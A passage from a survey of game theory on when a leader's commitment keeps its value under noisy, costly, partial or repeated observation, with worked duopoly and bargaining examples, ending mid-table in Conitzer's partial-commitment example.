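### Whether to blame the signal or the leader

Bagwell's proof depends on a follower who attributes any unexpected observation to error, however improbable, rather than to a deviation by the leader. Kim finds this belief unreasonable. He imagines a worker whose output matches her effort with probability 0.9999 and otherwise falls one unit short. If the employer sees output one unit below her equilibrium effort, the standard definition of equilibrium requires the employer to believe that she made the full effort and that the one-in-ten-thousand accident occurred. Kim thinks it more reasonable to believe that she made less effort. He cites experiments in which people's beliefs depart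 further from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, when they see a rare event.

Kim proposes a weaker requirement. If a signal has less than some small probability in equilibrium, the follower may believe anything about what the leader did after seeing it. In Bagwell's example, the follower can then treat c as proof of C, and the leader plays S in a pure equilibrium as long as errors are rare enough. The weaker requirement makes commitment possible but does not guarantee it, because it also admits the pure Cournot equilibrium and, in games with more actions, can admit a range of outcomes between Cournot and Stackelberg.

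A follower can reach Kim's conclusion without breaking Bayes' rule if leaders sometimes make mistakes. Adolph (1996), in *Commitment, Trembling Hand Imperfection and Observability in Games*, added such mistakes, called trembles, to Bagwell's model. Oechssler and Schlag report that trembles restore commitment. Huck and Müller instead report that play approaches the equilibrium of the simultaneous game when noise is small relative to trembles, but working through Bagwell's example supports Oechssler and Schlag's account.

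Suppose the leader means to play S but plays C by accident 5% of the time, and the signal is wrong 1% of the time. The follower then sees a correct c with probability 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 and a mistaken c with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. A follower who sees c should be 84% sure that the leader played C, so it answers with C, and after s it answers with S. Because the follower copies the signal, the leader does better by aiming for S, and it earns about 4.93 on average, including the times it plays C by accident.

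The pure Cournot equilibrium disappears. If the leader meant to play C but slipped 5% of the time, a follower who saw s would be 84% sure that the leader had played S, and would respond with S. The follower copies the signal whichever action it expects the leader to aim for, so the leader always prefers to aim for S. These results hold whenever false signals are rarer than slips and occur less than 1/4 of the time.

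In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader plays C with probability e, exactly the rate at which slips and false signals are equally common. This leader must deliberately make the occasional breach that a clumsier leader makes by accident. Adolph's result shows that the clumsy leader can be believed without deliberate randomising. Whether a published bonus works as a commitment then depends on whether firms pay managers on the wrong terms by mistake more often than rivals misread the right terms.

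## Costly observation, private information and priced inputs, 1997 to 2024

In Bagwell's model, the follower gets its signal for free and knows exactly what the leader wants, and the leader can carry out its choice without buying anything. But a rival who wants to read a manager's contract may have to hire investigators, and may know little about the owner's costs. The owner may also have to pay a specialist to make the commitment. From the late 1990s, economists changed these assumptions one at a time. Some changes restored the value of commitment, while others removed the value that mixed strategies had preserved.

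### Paying to look

Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, replaced observation errors with a fee. The follower can either pay to see the leader's action without error or not pay and see nothing.

In pure strategies, a fee for observing the leader's action reduces the value of commitment as much as errors in observation do. A follower who is already sure of the action won't pay even a cent to see it, so the leader plays as it would in the simultaneous game.

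Mixed strategies can again restore commitment. In Bagwell's example, the leader earns 5 if both players choose S and 4 if both choose C, and the follower wants to copy the leader. A follower who hasn't looked loses 1 if it guesses wrong. Let k be the cost of looking and m the probability that the leader plays S. Looking saves an average of 1 − m for a follower who would otherwise play S, and m for one who would otherwise play C. The follower is therefore willing to look only if m lies between k and 1 − k, which is impossible if k is above 1/2. For costs below 1/2, there are three equilibria.

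| Equilibrium | Leader plays S | Follower looks | Follower's choice without looking | Leader earns | Follower earns after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks | never | never | C | 4 | 4 |
| Commitment kept | with probability 1 − k | half the time | S | 5 | 2 + k |
| Commitment lost despite looking | with probability k | half the time | C | 4 | 4 − 3k |

In the equilibrium that preserves the value of commitment, the leader gets 5 from playing S, whether or not the follower looks. Playing C gives the leader 4 if the follower looks and 6 if not, which also averages 5 because the follower looks half the time. The leader plays C with probability k, which makes the follower's expected gain from looking equal to the fee, so the follower is also indifferent.

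The leader keeps its full commitment value here, however close k is to 1/2, whereas with misprints it lost a little more as errors became more common. The follower earns more when looking costs more, because the leader has to play C more often to make looking worthwhile. When k is above 1/2, the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which nobody looks.

That equilibrium is strict because a follower who looks pays the fee k and learns nothing useful. The equilibrium that preserves commitment again requires players to be indifferent between their actions. Adding the fee therefore doesn't settle the dispute over which equilibrium players would reach.

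### When the leader can choose any quantity

The probabilities are the same in the duopoly if firm 1 must choose between 6 and 4 units and firm 2 between 3 and 4. Firm 1 makes 6 units with probability 1 − k. Firm 2 looks at firm 1's output half the time and otherwise makes 3 units. Firm 1 earns the full Stackelberg profit of 18.

Now suppose both firms can make any amount. If firm 2 behaves as before, firm 1 still earns an average of 18 from making either 4 or 6 units. But making 5 units earns it 17.5 if firm 2 looks and replies with 3.5, and 20 if firm 2 makes 3 without looking. The average is 18.75, so firm 1 would rather make 5 units every time than randomise between 4 and 6.

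Other odds don't help. If firm 2 looks with probability p and otherwise makes r units, firm 1 earns on average

p × q₁(12 − q₁)/2 + (1 − p) × q₁(12 − q₁ − r).

Both parts are strictly concave, meaning that their graphs bend downwards throughout, so their sum has a single peak. Firm 1 chooses the output at that peak for certain. Firm 2 can work out that output and does not pay the fee, so p is zero and each firm makes 4 units, however small the fee is.

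In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (working paper 2005, journal article 2007), Morgan and Várdy proved this for contests such as lobbying, where rivals exert effort to win a prize. They add that the same reasoning applies to the standard quantity duopoly. The leader would like to be unpredictable, to give the follower a reason to look, but it will still choose its most profitable action. The result also holds if the rivals choose when to move, provided that the later mover can see for free only that the other has acted and must pay to learn the other's effort.

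Real firms also choose from a finite list of outputs, so the size of the steps between them matters. Suppose firm 1's output must be a multiple of d, while firm 2 can make any amount. Firm 1 can then be indifferent between at most two neighbouring outputs. Firm 2's best replies to them differ by d/2, and its profit falls by the square of any mistake in its own output. Observing firm 1's output is therefore worth at most d²/16 to firm 2, which is 0.0625 if firm 1 chooses in whole units and 0.000625 if it chooses in tenths. The mixed equilibrium survives only when observation costs less than that.

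A manager's bonus loses its commitment value in the same way. Owner 1's average profit is strictly concave in the bonus, however often firm 2 pays to read the contract, so he chooses a single bonus with certainty. Firm 2 then has no reason to pay to read the contract, and when the contract goes unread, the best bonus is zero. Morgan and Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) extends the result to price competition between differentiated products and to indirect commitments, in which a firm's action in one place changes its incentives in another. In all these games, equilibrium payoffs with a small observation fee are the same as with no observation.

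The 2013 article also shows that commitment regains its value if players are boundedly rational, as in quantal-response equilibrium, where people choose better options more often than worse ones. Because the leader sometimes makes mistakes, the follower has a reason to observe what the leader did, as in Adolph's model with a clumsy leader.

Luck can preserve the leader's advantage, just as mistakes can. Morgan and Várdy contrast their contests with tournaments, in which the follower can pay to see the result of the leader's effort instead of the effort itself. A long jumper, for example, can see how far a rival jumped but not how hard the rival tried. Because the distance depends partly on chance, it is worth knowing even if the effort was entirely predictable. Morgan and Várdy find that the leader's advantage survives completely in tournaments if the cost of looking is low enough.

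In the duopoly, suppose that firm 1's actual output is one unit above or below its plan, with equal odds. Looking is then worth 0.25 to firm 2 whatever firm 1 plans. If the fee is lower than that, firm 2 always looks, no player has to randomise, and the Cournot equilibrium disappears. Firm 1 plans 6 units and earns 17.5 on average, compared with 4 units and 15 if looking were impossible. But an owner chooses a contract's terms deliberately, without this element of luck, so a rival who can predict the terms doesn't need to read them.

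### Buying a better view

In these models, the follower buys either a perfect view or nothing. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the follower buy any degree of precision, as a defendant might spend more or less on investigating the plaintiff's evidence. The signal shows the leader's true effort with a probability equal to the precision. Otherwise it shows an effort level drawn at random with the same probabilities the leader used to choose its own, and the follower can't tell which kind of signal it has received. The cost rises without limit as precision approaches 100%.

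If the leader doesn't randomise, the follower buys no precision and the outcome is the same as in a simultaneous contest. But Pelosse argues that a leader who is the favourite to win can preserve its whole advantage by randomising between its usual effort as leader and slightly more. The leader then earns more than it would if the follower could observe its effort perfectly and for free.

It isn't clear what keeps the leader to this lottery. In the model, the leader asks a trusted party to make the draw, but the follower can't see whether the leader has done so. The leader could secretly skip the draw and choose its single best effort, as firm 1 did with its 5 units. In Pelosse's proof, such a leader gets only its payoff from the simultaneous contest, as if the follower would notice the change and stop buying information. The result therefore seems to hold only if the follower can verify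 the lottery.

### Leaders whose motives vary

A leader can be unpredictable without randomising if it knows something that the follower doesn't. Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, kept Bagwell's noisy signals but gave the leader private information that doesn't directly affect the follower's payoff, such as the leader's own costs. Leaders with different costs choose different actions, so even a follower who knows what each type of leader would do needs the signal to infer what this one did.

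The duopoly shows how uncertainty about the leader and noise in the signal have opposite effects. Suppose only firm 1 knows its cost advantage, which averages zero and adds to its margin on every unit. Firm 2 sees a report of firm 1's output with an error that also averages zero. The cost advantage and the error are normally distributed, each with a spread that is small relative to output.

When the report is one unit higher than expected, firm 2 raises its estimate of firm 1's output by some amount λ between 0 and 1. It attributes the rest to error. Firm 2's best reply falls by half a unit for each unit it expects from firm 1, so every extra unit from firm 1 lowers firm 2's output by λ/2 on average. If firm 1 has average costs and makes a units, its margin is (12 − a)/2. At its best output, this margin must equal the revenue it loses on its existing units by making one more, which is a(1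 − λ/2). Solving for a gives

a = 12/(3 − λ).

This is the Cournot output of 4 at λ = 0 and the Stackelberg output of 6 at λ = 1. The value of λ depends only on how widely firm 1's cost advantage varies compared with the reporting error. The table gives both as standard deviations.

| Spread of cost advantage ÷ spread of error | λ | Output of firm 1 at average cost | Its average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
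| 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.63 | 0.1 | 4.14 | 16.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 17.28 |
| 3.3 | 0.9 | 5.71 | 17.96 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 5.97 | 18.00 |

Bagwell's theorem corresponds to the top row, where the follower is certain of the leader's costs and so attributes an unusual report to a misprint, however small the error. With any fixed amount of uncertainty about costs, the outcome approaches Stackelberg as the error shrinks, because an unusual rival becomes a more likely explanation for the report than a misprint.

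Maggi found that with small noise, every equilibrium outcome is close to the Stackelberg outcome, except that leaders within some range of types may all choose the same action, which is called pooling. The follower then learns nothing new about leaders in that range from a report. This suggests that rivals have a reason to read managers' contracts when owners in an industry have different reasons for choosing different bonuses, but not when everybody uses the same standard terms.

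Pooling also explains why private information doesn't restore the value of commitment in Adolph and Wolfstetter's chain-store model, where incumbents announce the same plan whether or not they can commit to it. Suppose one incumbent in ten can commit, entrants stay out if they think a fight is more likely than not, and reports are wrong 5% of the time. If only committed incumbents announced a plan to fight, an entrant who saw such a report would be at least 68% sure the incumbent was committed, and would stay out of the markets where the plan called for a fight. An uncommitted incumbent would therefore make the same announcement, which costs it nothing. In Maggi's model, by contrast, copying another type requires producing that type's output.

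### When someone else sells the commitment

Mixed equilibria raise a different problem when the leader has to buy an input before it can act. For example, an incumbent that wants to deter entry with a new plant needs someone to build the plant. In Bhaskar's *Games Played in a Contracting Environment* (2005), each supplier controls the input for one action and sets its price, which only the buyer sees.

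If the buyer is certain to take the action, the supplier can charge the full difference in value between that action and the buyer's next-best option. But if the buyer randomises, it must be indifferent between its options at current prices. Any supplier with a positive margin could then make the sale for certain by cutting its price very slightly, so in equilibrium the price must equal cost.

As a result, buyers may gain from failing to coordinate. In one of Bhaskar's examples, two buyers each get 1 if both choose L, 2 if both choose H, and nothing if they choose differently. If both choose L for certain, each supplier charges 1 and the buyers keep nothing. If both randomise, they often choose differently, but the suppliers sell the inputs at cost and each buyer keeps 2/3 on average.

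Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, applied this mechanism to leaders and followers. Suppose the leader in Bagwell's example can play S only with an input that costs its only supplier nothing to produce. If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the supplier charges 1. The leader still plays S but is left with 4, so the supplier takes the whole commitment value. With 1% noise, the leader has to randomise to preserve commitment, and the supplier's price falls to zero. The leader then earns 4.99, which gives it almost all of the gain that the supplier took under perfect observation.

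In this setting, the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium no longer approximates the outcome under perfect observation. Bhaskar finds that mixed equilibria can still approximate the players' actions but not the supplier's profits, so the failure is in how the money is divided. The same is true when the follower pays to observe. According to the earlier working paper, the problem can be avoided if the action needs no commitment or if Bhaskar's price setters have no monopoly power.

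The argument also requires that prices can change by arbitrarily small amounts. At 1% noise, the supplier makes the sale 99% of the time, so undercutting can raise its sales by only about 1%. If it must change its price in steps of 0.01, then at any price up to 1, a cut loses at least as much revenue as it gains. The supplier could then keep nearly all of the commitment value. The failure may therefore matter little when the noise is slight and fees come in round numbers.

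The problem can extend to delegates who set their own fees. Some of them resemble the suppliers in these models, although Bhaskar distinguishes those suppliers from the parties in strategic delegation, where one principal controls all of the agent's actions. Suppose an owner can get the effect of S only by hiring one negotiator, known for never backing down, and would otherwise play C in person. If the other side is sure to learn of the hiring, the negotiator can charge up to the full commitment value. If the other side might be misinformed, the owner must sometimes go without the negotiator to keep news of the hiring credible. The negotiator then has a reason to cut the fee slightly to secure the job every time, and the fee falls towards what other work would pay.

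If a manager will run the firm under either kind of contract and charges the same fee for both, the fee doesn't affect which contract the owner chooses. The owner can then randomise over contracts while hiring him for certain, so the manager has no reason to lower his fee. If he charges extra for working under aggressive terms, he has reason to lower only that surcharge. Where many equally good delegates compete for the job, fees are already close to cost, so noise doesn't lower them further.

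### Offers that the other side can misread

Bagwell's theorem excludes ties between the follower's replies. Ties are normal in bargaining, because a party who makes a final offer wants to leave the other side barely willing to accept. Wolitzky (2023), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studies a claimant who demands a share of a pie worth 1 and a responder who sees the demand with noise. The claimant can demand more than the whole pie, which would make the responder worse off accepting than refusing. For example, a factory might pollute so much that the regulator would rather close it, but the regulator has only imperfect readings of the pollution.

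There is always an equilibrium in which the claimant demands too much and the responder refuses whatever signal it sees. If the signal is informative enough, there are also equilibria with some agreement, and in all of them the claimant demands exactly the whole pie. If the claimant were known to demand less, the responder would accept after every signal, and the claimant would then ask for more. A demand for the whole pie leaves the responder indifferent, so it can accept whenever the signal falls below a cutoff and refuse otherwise. It must refuse some of the time, because if it always accepted, the claimant would ask for more.

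The cutoff has to make a demand of 1 the claimant's best choice. A slightly larger demand brings in more from each agreement but makes agreement less likely, and at the right cutoff the two effects cancel. With normally distributed noise, agreement occurs about 95% of the time if the standard deviation is a tenth of the pie, 70% if it is half of the pie, and 38% if it equals the whole pie. (Wolitzky gives the 70% figure for a variance of 0.5, but the equilibrium condition yields it for a standard deviation of 0.5.)

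At any noise level, the claimant's expected payoff equals the probability of agreement, and the responder's is zero. As the noise vanishes, agreement becomes certain and the claimant gets everything, as in ordinary bargaining with a final offer. Wolitzky identifies this as a noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, although the claimant never randomises. The value of moving first therefore falls gradually as noise increases, because more deals fail, which hurts the claimant without helping the responder.

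A promise that the demand is modest doesn't help, because a claimant with an excessive demand would make the same promise. A visible payment can help if it is large enough. If the claimant can take at most 1.5, it can take all of that and hand back 0.5 in cash that the responder can count. The responder then can't do any worse than this, so it can accept every time.

When the two sides take turns making offers, a player does better when the other side reads its offers accurately and when it reads the other side's offers poorly. Wolitzky gives the example of a firm whose skilled lawyers write clear contracts and whose busy chief executive can't pay much attention to counteroffers.

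These results depend on the responder getting some information for free. According to Wolitzky, if all information were costly, only the equilibria without agreement would remain under the same technical assumptions about signals. The reason is the one Morgan and Várdy found, that the claimant has a single best demand and so won't randomise. It is also unclear which equilibrium to expect. The equilibrium with the most agreement is the natural one if the signal itself matters slightly to the responder, as early pollution readings might. But if the responder's taste for accepting varies at random, the only pure equilibrium has the claimant demanding as much as it can.

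### When the follower has a reason to look

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, a University of Innsbruck working paper, trace most of these results to whether the follower gains anything by learning what the leader did.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer measure the value of information to the follower within a single game, in which chance decides whether the follower is informed and the leader knows only the odds. The value is the difference between what an informed and an uninformed follower earn in the same equilibrium. Comparing the follower's profits in the Stackelberg and Cournot games is misleading, because firm 1 knows whether firm 2 can see its output and behaves differently in the two games. In the duopoly, firm 2 earns 9 when it sees firm 1's output and 16 when it doesn't, which makes information appear to hurt it.

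In their example, the leader gets 7 with a successful commitment and 6 without one. The leader always commits if the follower is informed with probability above 3/4, and never commits if that probability is below 2/3. In both cases an uninformed follower guesses correctly, so information is worth nothing. Between 2/3 and 3/4 the leader randomises, and an informed follower earns 10/3 on average, compared with 8/3 for an uninformed one.

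Information has no value in any pure equilibrium where the follower knows the leader's preferences. It can have value if the leader randomises, or if leaders with different private information act differently. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that a follower who is free to ignore a signal or decline to buy it will do so when the information is worthless, so the leader gains nothing by committing. Commitment can still work when the follower can't avoid seeing the truth, which is why it works above 3/4 in their example even though information is worth nothing there.

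They claim that a positive value of information is necessary and sufficient for commitment to have value in such cases, but Bagwell's example doesn't exactly fit either condition. In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium at 1% noise, the signal is worth nothing to the follower, yet the leader keeps 99% of its commitment value. In the looking-cost equilibrium where the leader plays S with probability k, a look is worth k to the follower, but the leader earns only 4.

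Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's practical argument is more convincing. The results showing that commitment is fragile require a follower who is certain of the leader's behaviour and so has no reason to check it. Real followers are usually somewhat unsure of the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so observing the leader's action is useful to them if their best reply depends on it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also cite laboratory studies, including one by Morgan and Várdy in 2004, in which commitment kept its value when observation cost little.

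Firm 2's doubt about firm 1's output still has to be large enough to justify the cost of looking. In the duopoly, if that output varies through luck or error, looking raises firm 2's expected profit by a quarter of the variance, so firm 2 will pay a fee of k only if the standard deviation is at least 2√k. For a fee of 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.2 units is enough. For a fee of 1, which is a ninth of firm 2's Stackelberg profit, it has to be 2 units, equal to the difference between firm 1's Cournot and Stackelberg outputs. If the standard deviation is smaller, firm 2 won't look, and firm 1 gains nothing by committing.

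## How clear a view commitment needs

A rival may also learn about a contract without paying, for instance through a leak or the trade press. How much commitment value survives then depends on the kind of view the rival gets. It may be a blurred view, in which any report could be wrong, or a clear look, which shows the rival the true contract with some probability and otherwise shows nothing. The two can support commitment differently even when they are equally informative on average.

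### A clear look and a blurred view

In Bagwell's example, if the follower sees the leader's action clearly with probability p and otherwise assumes it was S, the follower can hold the leader to S in pure strategies when p is at least 1/2. A clear look is never wrong, so a follower who sees C knows the leader did not play S, even if the follower was certain of S beforehand.

A clear look can also remove the Cournot equilibrium. If the follower assumes C when it sees nothing, a leader who switches to S gets 5 with probability p and 3 otherwise, or 3 + 2p on average. When p is above 1/2, this is more than the 4 the leader gets from playing C. So if the follower makes its best reply to what it sees, the only outcome is S when p is above 1/2 and C when p is below 1/2.

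When others observe a commitment with error, the Cournot equilibrium exists at every error rate. Commitment keeps its value only in the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens defended, which exists up to an error rate of 1/4 in Turocy's calculations.

| | Clear look with probability p | Report wrong with probability e |
|---|---|---|
| Leader can commit to S | if p is at least 1/2 | if e is at most 1/4 |
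| Kind of equilibrium | pure | mixed |
| Cournot equilibrium also exists | only if p is at most 1/2 | always |

### The condition behind both thresholds

Let T be the temptation, or what the leader gains by playing C instead of S, and let G be what the favourable response is worth to the leader. In Bagwell's example, T is 1 whatever the follower plays, and G is 2 whatever the leader plays. Payoffs with this property are called additive. Playing S is worthwhile only if it makes the favourable response more likely by at least T/G, and this condition explains both thresholds.

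The signals limit how much more likely it can become. Write P(z | S) for the probability of signal z when the leader plays S, and P(z | C) for its probability when the leader plays C. If the follower answers z favourably with probability r(z), then playing S instead of C raises the probability of a favourable response by

Σ r(z) × [P(z | S) − P(z | C)],

where the sum runs over all signals. The total is largest if the follower responds favourably to every signal that is more likely under S and unfavourably to every other signal. It then equals

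I = ½ Σ |P(z | S) − P(z | C)|.

Statisticians call this number the total variation distance. It measures the informativeness of the signals, from 0 if both actions produce the same signals equally often to 1 if the follower can always tell them apart. The leader can be willing to play S only if

I × G ≥ T.

If others get a clear look at the contract with probability p, informativeness I equals p. If they get a report with error rate e below 1/2, I = 1 − 2e. When the temptation T is 1 and the value of the favourable response G is 2, I must be at least 1/2, so p must be at least 1/2 or e at most 1/4. A report that arrives 60% of the time and is wrong in 5% of those cases has informativeness 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is just enough. If the temptation were only 0.2 and G were still 2, a clear look one time in ten would be enough, as would a report that is wrong 45% of the time. If the temptation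 exceeds the value of the favourable response, even a perfect view is not enough.

The condition is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee commitment, because the follower also has to be willing to act on the signals. In a pure equilibrium, the follower ignores any signal that a committed leader could have produced. A breach is therefore deterred only if it produces signals that a committed leader never produces, with probability at least T/G. The probability that a breach produces such signals is p under a clear look and zero in Bagwell's noisy game.

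False alarms are therefore worse for pure commitment than missed breaches. Suppose an auditor catches 60% of breaches and never accuses an innocent firm. Informativeness is 0.6, and the leader can commit in pure strategies. If another auditor catches 99% of breaches but raises a false alarm in 1% of honest cases, informativeness is 0.98, yet pure commitment fails. The Cournot equilibrium still exists with the first auditor, however, because a clean report doesn't prove that the leader played S, and a follower who expects C will assume the auditor missed a breach.

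The formula needs a correction when payoffs are not additive. In the duopoly where firm 1 chooses between 6 and 4 units and firm 2 between 3 and 4, cutting back from 6 to 4 raises firm 1's payoff by 2 if firm 2 makes 3 units and by 4 if firm 2 makes 4. A clear look still supports the commitment when p is at least 1/2. A blurred report needs an informativeness of at least 0.6, or an error rate of at most 20%, because false reports sometimes lead firm 2 to make 4 units, which is when firm 1 gives up the most by keeping the commitment. The Cournot equilibrium also survives over a wider range under a clear look, up to p = 2/3.

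If firms can choose any output, the contract keeps some commitment value however small the chance that the rival sees it. Suppose firm 2 sees the bonus in the contract of firm 1's manager with probability p, and that manager can't tell whether it has. Owner 1 then sets the bonus knowing that firm 2 can react only if it has seen the contract. His best bonus is 6p/(3 − p) per unit, and firm 1 makes 12/(3 − p) units. If the contract leaks half of the time, the bonus is 1.2, firm 1 makes 4.8 units and owner 1 earns 17.28, which preserves 64% of the commitment value. If it leaks one time in ten, he keeps about 13%. A fee for reading the contract would eliminate all of the commitment value, but a leak preserves some because it reaches firm 2 whether or not firm 2 wants the information.

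### Dispositions that others can partly see

A known disposition can commit a person much as a contract does. The philosopher David Gauthier used this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to argue that it can be rational for people to keep agreements even when breaking them would benefit them more. He compared a straightforward maximizer, who always does what brings the most benefit, with a constrained maximizer, who cooperates only with people who seem likely to cooperate too.

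Only constrained maximizers would find partners if everyone's disposition were transparent, but straightforward maximizers would do better by exploiting them if dispositions were completely hidden. Gauthier thought real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

His threshold is easiest to see in a prisoners' dilemma that pays 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the exploited cooperator 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability m, and one of them falls for a straightforward maximizer with probability x. Average earnings are then

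- constrained maximizer: 1 + rm − (1 − r)x
- straightforward maximizer: 1 + 2rx.

The constrained maximizer does better if

m/x > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

The likelihood of successful recognition divided by the likelihood of exploitation must exceed 2 plus the ratio of everyone else to constrained maximizers. This threshold is just over 2 if nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, 3 if half the population is, and 11 if one person in ten is. For other payoffs, Gauthier's formula replaces the 2 with the gain from exploiting someone divided by the gain from cooperating, and multiplies the second term by the loss from being exploited divided by the gain from cooperating. The philosopher Mintoff summarizes the condition as requiring that the others be cooperative enough and know enough about how each person is disposed.

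Gauthier's sum leaves out a case that Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added. One constrained maximizer may correctly trust another who mistakenly distrusts him, so that he becomes the victim of an accident. Suppose each constrained maximizer misjudges any partner with probability e, independently of what the partner thinks. Constrained maximizers then earn 1 + r − e on average and straightforward maximizers earn 1 + 2re, so constraint pays if

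e < r/(1 + 2r).

The error rate must be below 1/3 if almost everyone is a constrained maximizer, below 1/4 if half are, and below 1/12 if one in ten is. The limit of 1/3 is higher than the 1/4 in Bagwell's example, although the temptation and the value of the favourable response are the same. A constrained maximizer doesn't cooperate with a partner they distrust, so they forgo the gain from giving in to temptation less often than a leader who always plays S.

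Franssen still considered the argument defective as an account of strategic choice, because he thought it applies only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. This restriction is serious because nobody can take r as given if everyone chooses a disposition, and when r is close to zero, constraint brings no advantage even to very accurate judges of character.

As with secret renegotiation, someone whom others have correctly recognised as cooperative would still gain by defecting at the last moment. Translucency deters this only if the change of mind is visible too. If the partner notices it in time with probability α and then defects too, defecting earns 3 − 2α on average. Cooperating earns 2, so it is at least as good once α reaches 1/2, which is also the clear-look threshold.

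### Preferences that evolve

*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, models dispositions as selected by evolution rather than chosen. Members of a large population meet in pairs and play a game according to their preferences, which may differ from the material payoffs. The material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Depending on the version of the model, each player sees the partner's preferences always, never, or with a fixed probability p.

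If players always see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give the population a higher average payoff. If they never see them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and every strict Nash equilibrium is stable. Dekel and colleagues found that for pure-strategy outcomes these conclusions mostly also hold when observation is almost certain or very unlikely. The exception is that an inefficient strict equilibrium is stable with no observation, but even the smallest chance of observation may make it unstable.

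The prisoners' dilemma shows how this can happen. At first everyone defects and earns 1. Then a few mutants appear who are indifferent between all outcomes. They cooperate when they recognise another mutant, which happens with probability p, and otherwise defect. Cooperating costs a mutant 1 and brings its partner 2, so two mutants who meet earn 1 + p each on average. They earn 1 against everyone else, so they do better than the defectors for any p above zero, and universal defection is unstable.

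The mutants are safe because they never misjudge a player they see clearly, so they never cooperate with a defector. If they misjudge with probability e, they earn exactly what Franssen's constrained maximizers earn above. At an error rate of 1%, they spread only if they already make up slightly more than 1% of the population. A smaller group loses more by mistakenly cooperating with defectors than it gains when its members occasionally meet each other.

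*A Note on The Evolution of Preferences* (Pardo, 2015) traces the surprising instability to this assumption that observed preferences are never wrong. The published version, *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (2017), shows that if the signals are almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria are stable, no matter how often players receive them. Frequent poor signals therefore can't replace rare good ones in this model, although a player who could combine many poor signals about the same partner would learn a lot. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extends the model with a fixed p to several populations, which suits games whose players have different roles.

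### Many looks at the same player

Several weak reports about one choice can together be as informative as a good one. A report that is wrong 40% of the time has an informativeness of only 0.2, which is too little for commitment in Bagwell's example. The majority of eleven independent reports of this kind is right about 75% of the time, which raises informativeness just above the required 1/2. But either action can produce any combination of reports, so a follower who is certain that the leader chose S will dismiss even eleven reports of C.

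Levine and Martinelli (1998), in *Reputation with noisy precommitment*, examine this problem for a leader who must choose an action once and then faces a series of short-lived followers. Only the leader knows how long the game will last. Because the noise in the followers' signals vanishes over time, a leader with a long future might be expected to choose the Stackelberg action. But if the followers are sure of this, they may ignore their signals, and then the leader has no reason to choose it. They show that a sufficiently informative signal, together with some chance that the leader picks another action by mistake, resolves this paradox.

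The signals must be strong enough to outweigh the follower's confidence in the leader. Suppose a leader who aims for S slips 5% of the time, so that S starts out 19 times as likely as C. If 40% of reports are wrong, each report of C multiplies the odds of C against S by 1.5, and the follower needs eight more reports of C than of S before it changes its reply. After a breach, eleven reports will rarely produce that margin, but about forty will produce it more than half the time, which is enough to hold the leader to S.

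A leader who chooses anew in every period can instead build a reputation. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, studied a long-lived player whose short-lived opponents see noisy signals of its past play. They found that as the player becomes very patient, its payoff in every Nash equilibrium approaches the Stackelberg payoff. This holds for generic payoffs if the player's different strategies produce different frequencies of observed outcomes.

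The argument starts from a small doubt about what kind of leader the followers face. Suppose one leader in a hundred always plays S by nature, signals are wrong 10% of the time, and each follower sees all earlier signals but not the current one. A follower plays C only if it expects S at most half of the time. It then expects the signal s at most half of the time too, whereas a leader who always plays S produces s 90% of the time. Each such period therefore raises the logarithm of the followers' belief in a committed leader by an average of at least

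0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

The logarithm of a belief that starts at 1% can rise by at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 before the belief reaches certainty. A leader who always plays S will therefore meet, on average, at most about 12.5 followers who play C, however long the game lasts and however other leaders behave. The leader loses 2 with each of them, so the average total loss is at most about 25, which is small for a patient player.

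At an error rate of 40%, which would rule out commitment in a single encounter, the limit is about 230 followers. The argument fails only at 50%, where the signals carry no information. Below that rate, repetition makes commitment possible if the leader can wait long enough.

Fudenberg and Levine's Stackelberg payoff also covers public commitments to mixed strategies. In Bagwell's example, followers play S if they know the leader plays S slightly more than half the time. A leader with this reputation earns almost 5.5, more than the 5 from always playing S.

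Such reputations don't last for ever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that under noisy public observation a player can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium without uncertainty about its type. A leader whom followers trust almost completely can play C now and then, because they will blame an occasional c on noise. But as the lapses accumulate, followers eventually learn that the leader isn't committed. This is compatible with the 1992 result, since a patient leader can collect most of the gain before the reputation fades. A firm that has renewed the same kind of manager's contract for many years may be in this position, unlike a firm that signs one contract for one contest.

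### Commitments that others see only in part

Others may see one part of a commitment perfectly and another part not at all. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) studied this for security games, where a defender allocates guards and an attacker watches for a while before choosing a target. The attacker may learn how often a guard stands at the visible gate, but not which of two hidden posts the guard takes on other days.

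Conitzer groups together the leader's actions that outsiders cannot tell apart. The leader can build a reputation for how often it uses each group. Within a group, it must do whatever is best for itself, because nobody would notice if it did something else.

In Conitzer's example, the leader chooses among a, b, c and d, and the follower chooses A or B. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
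|---|---|---|
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
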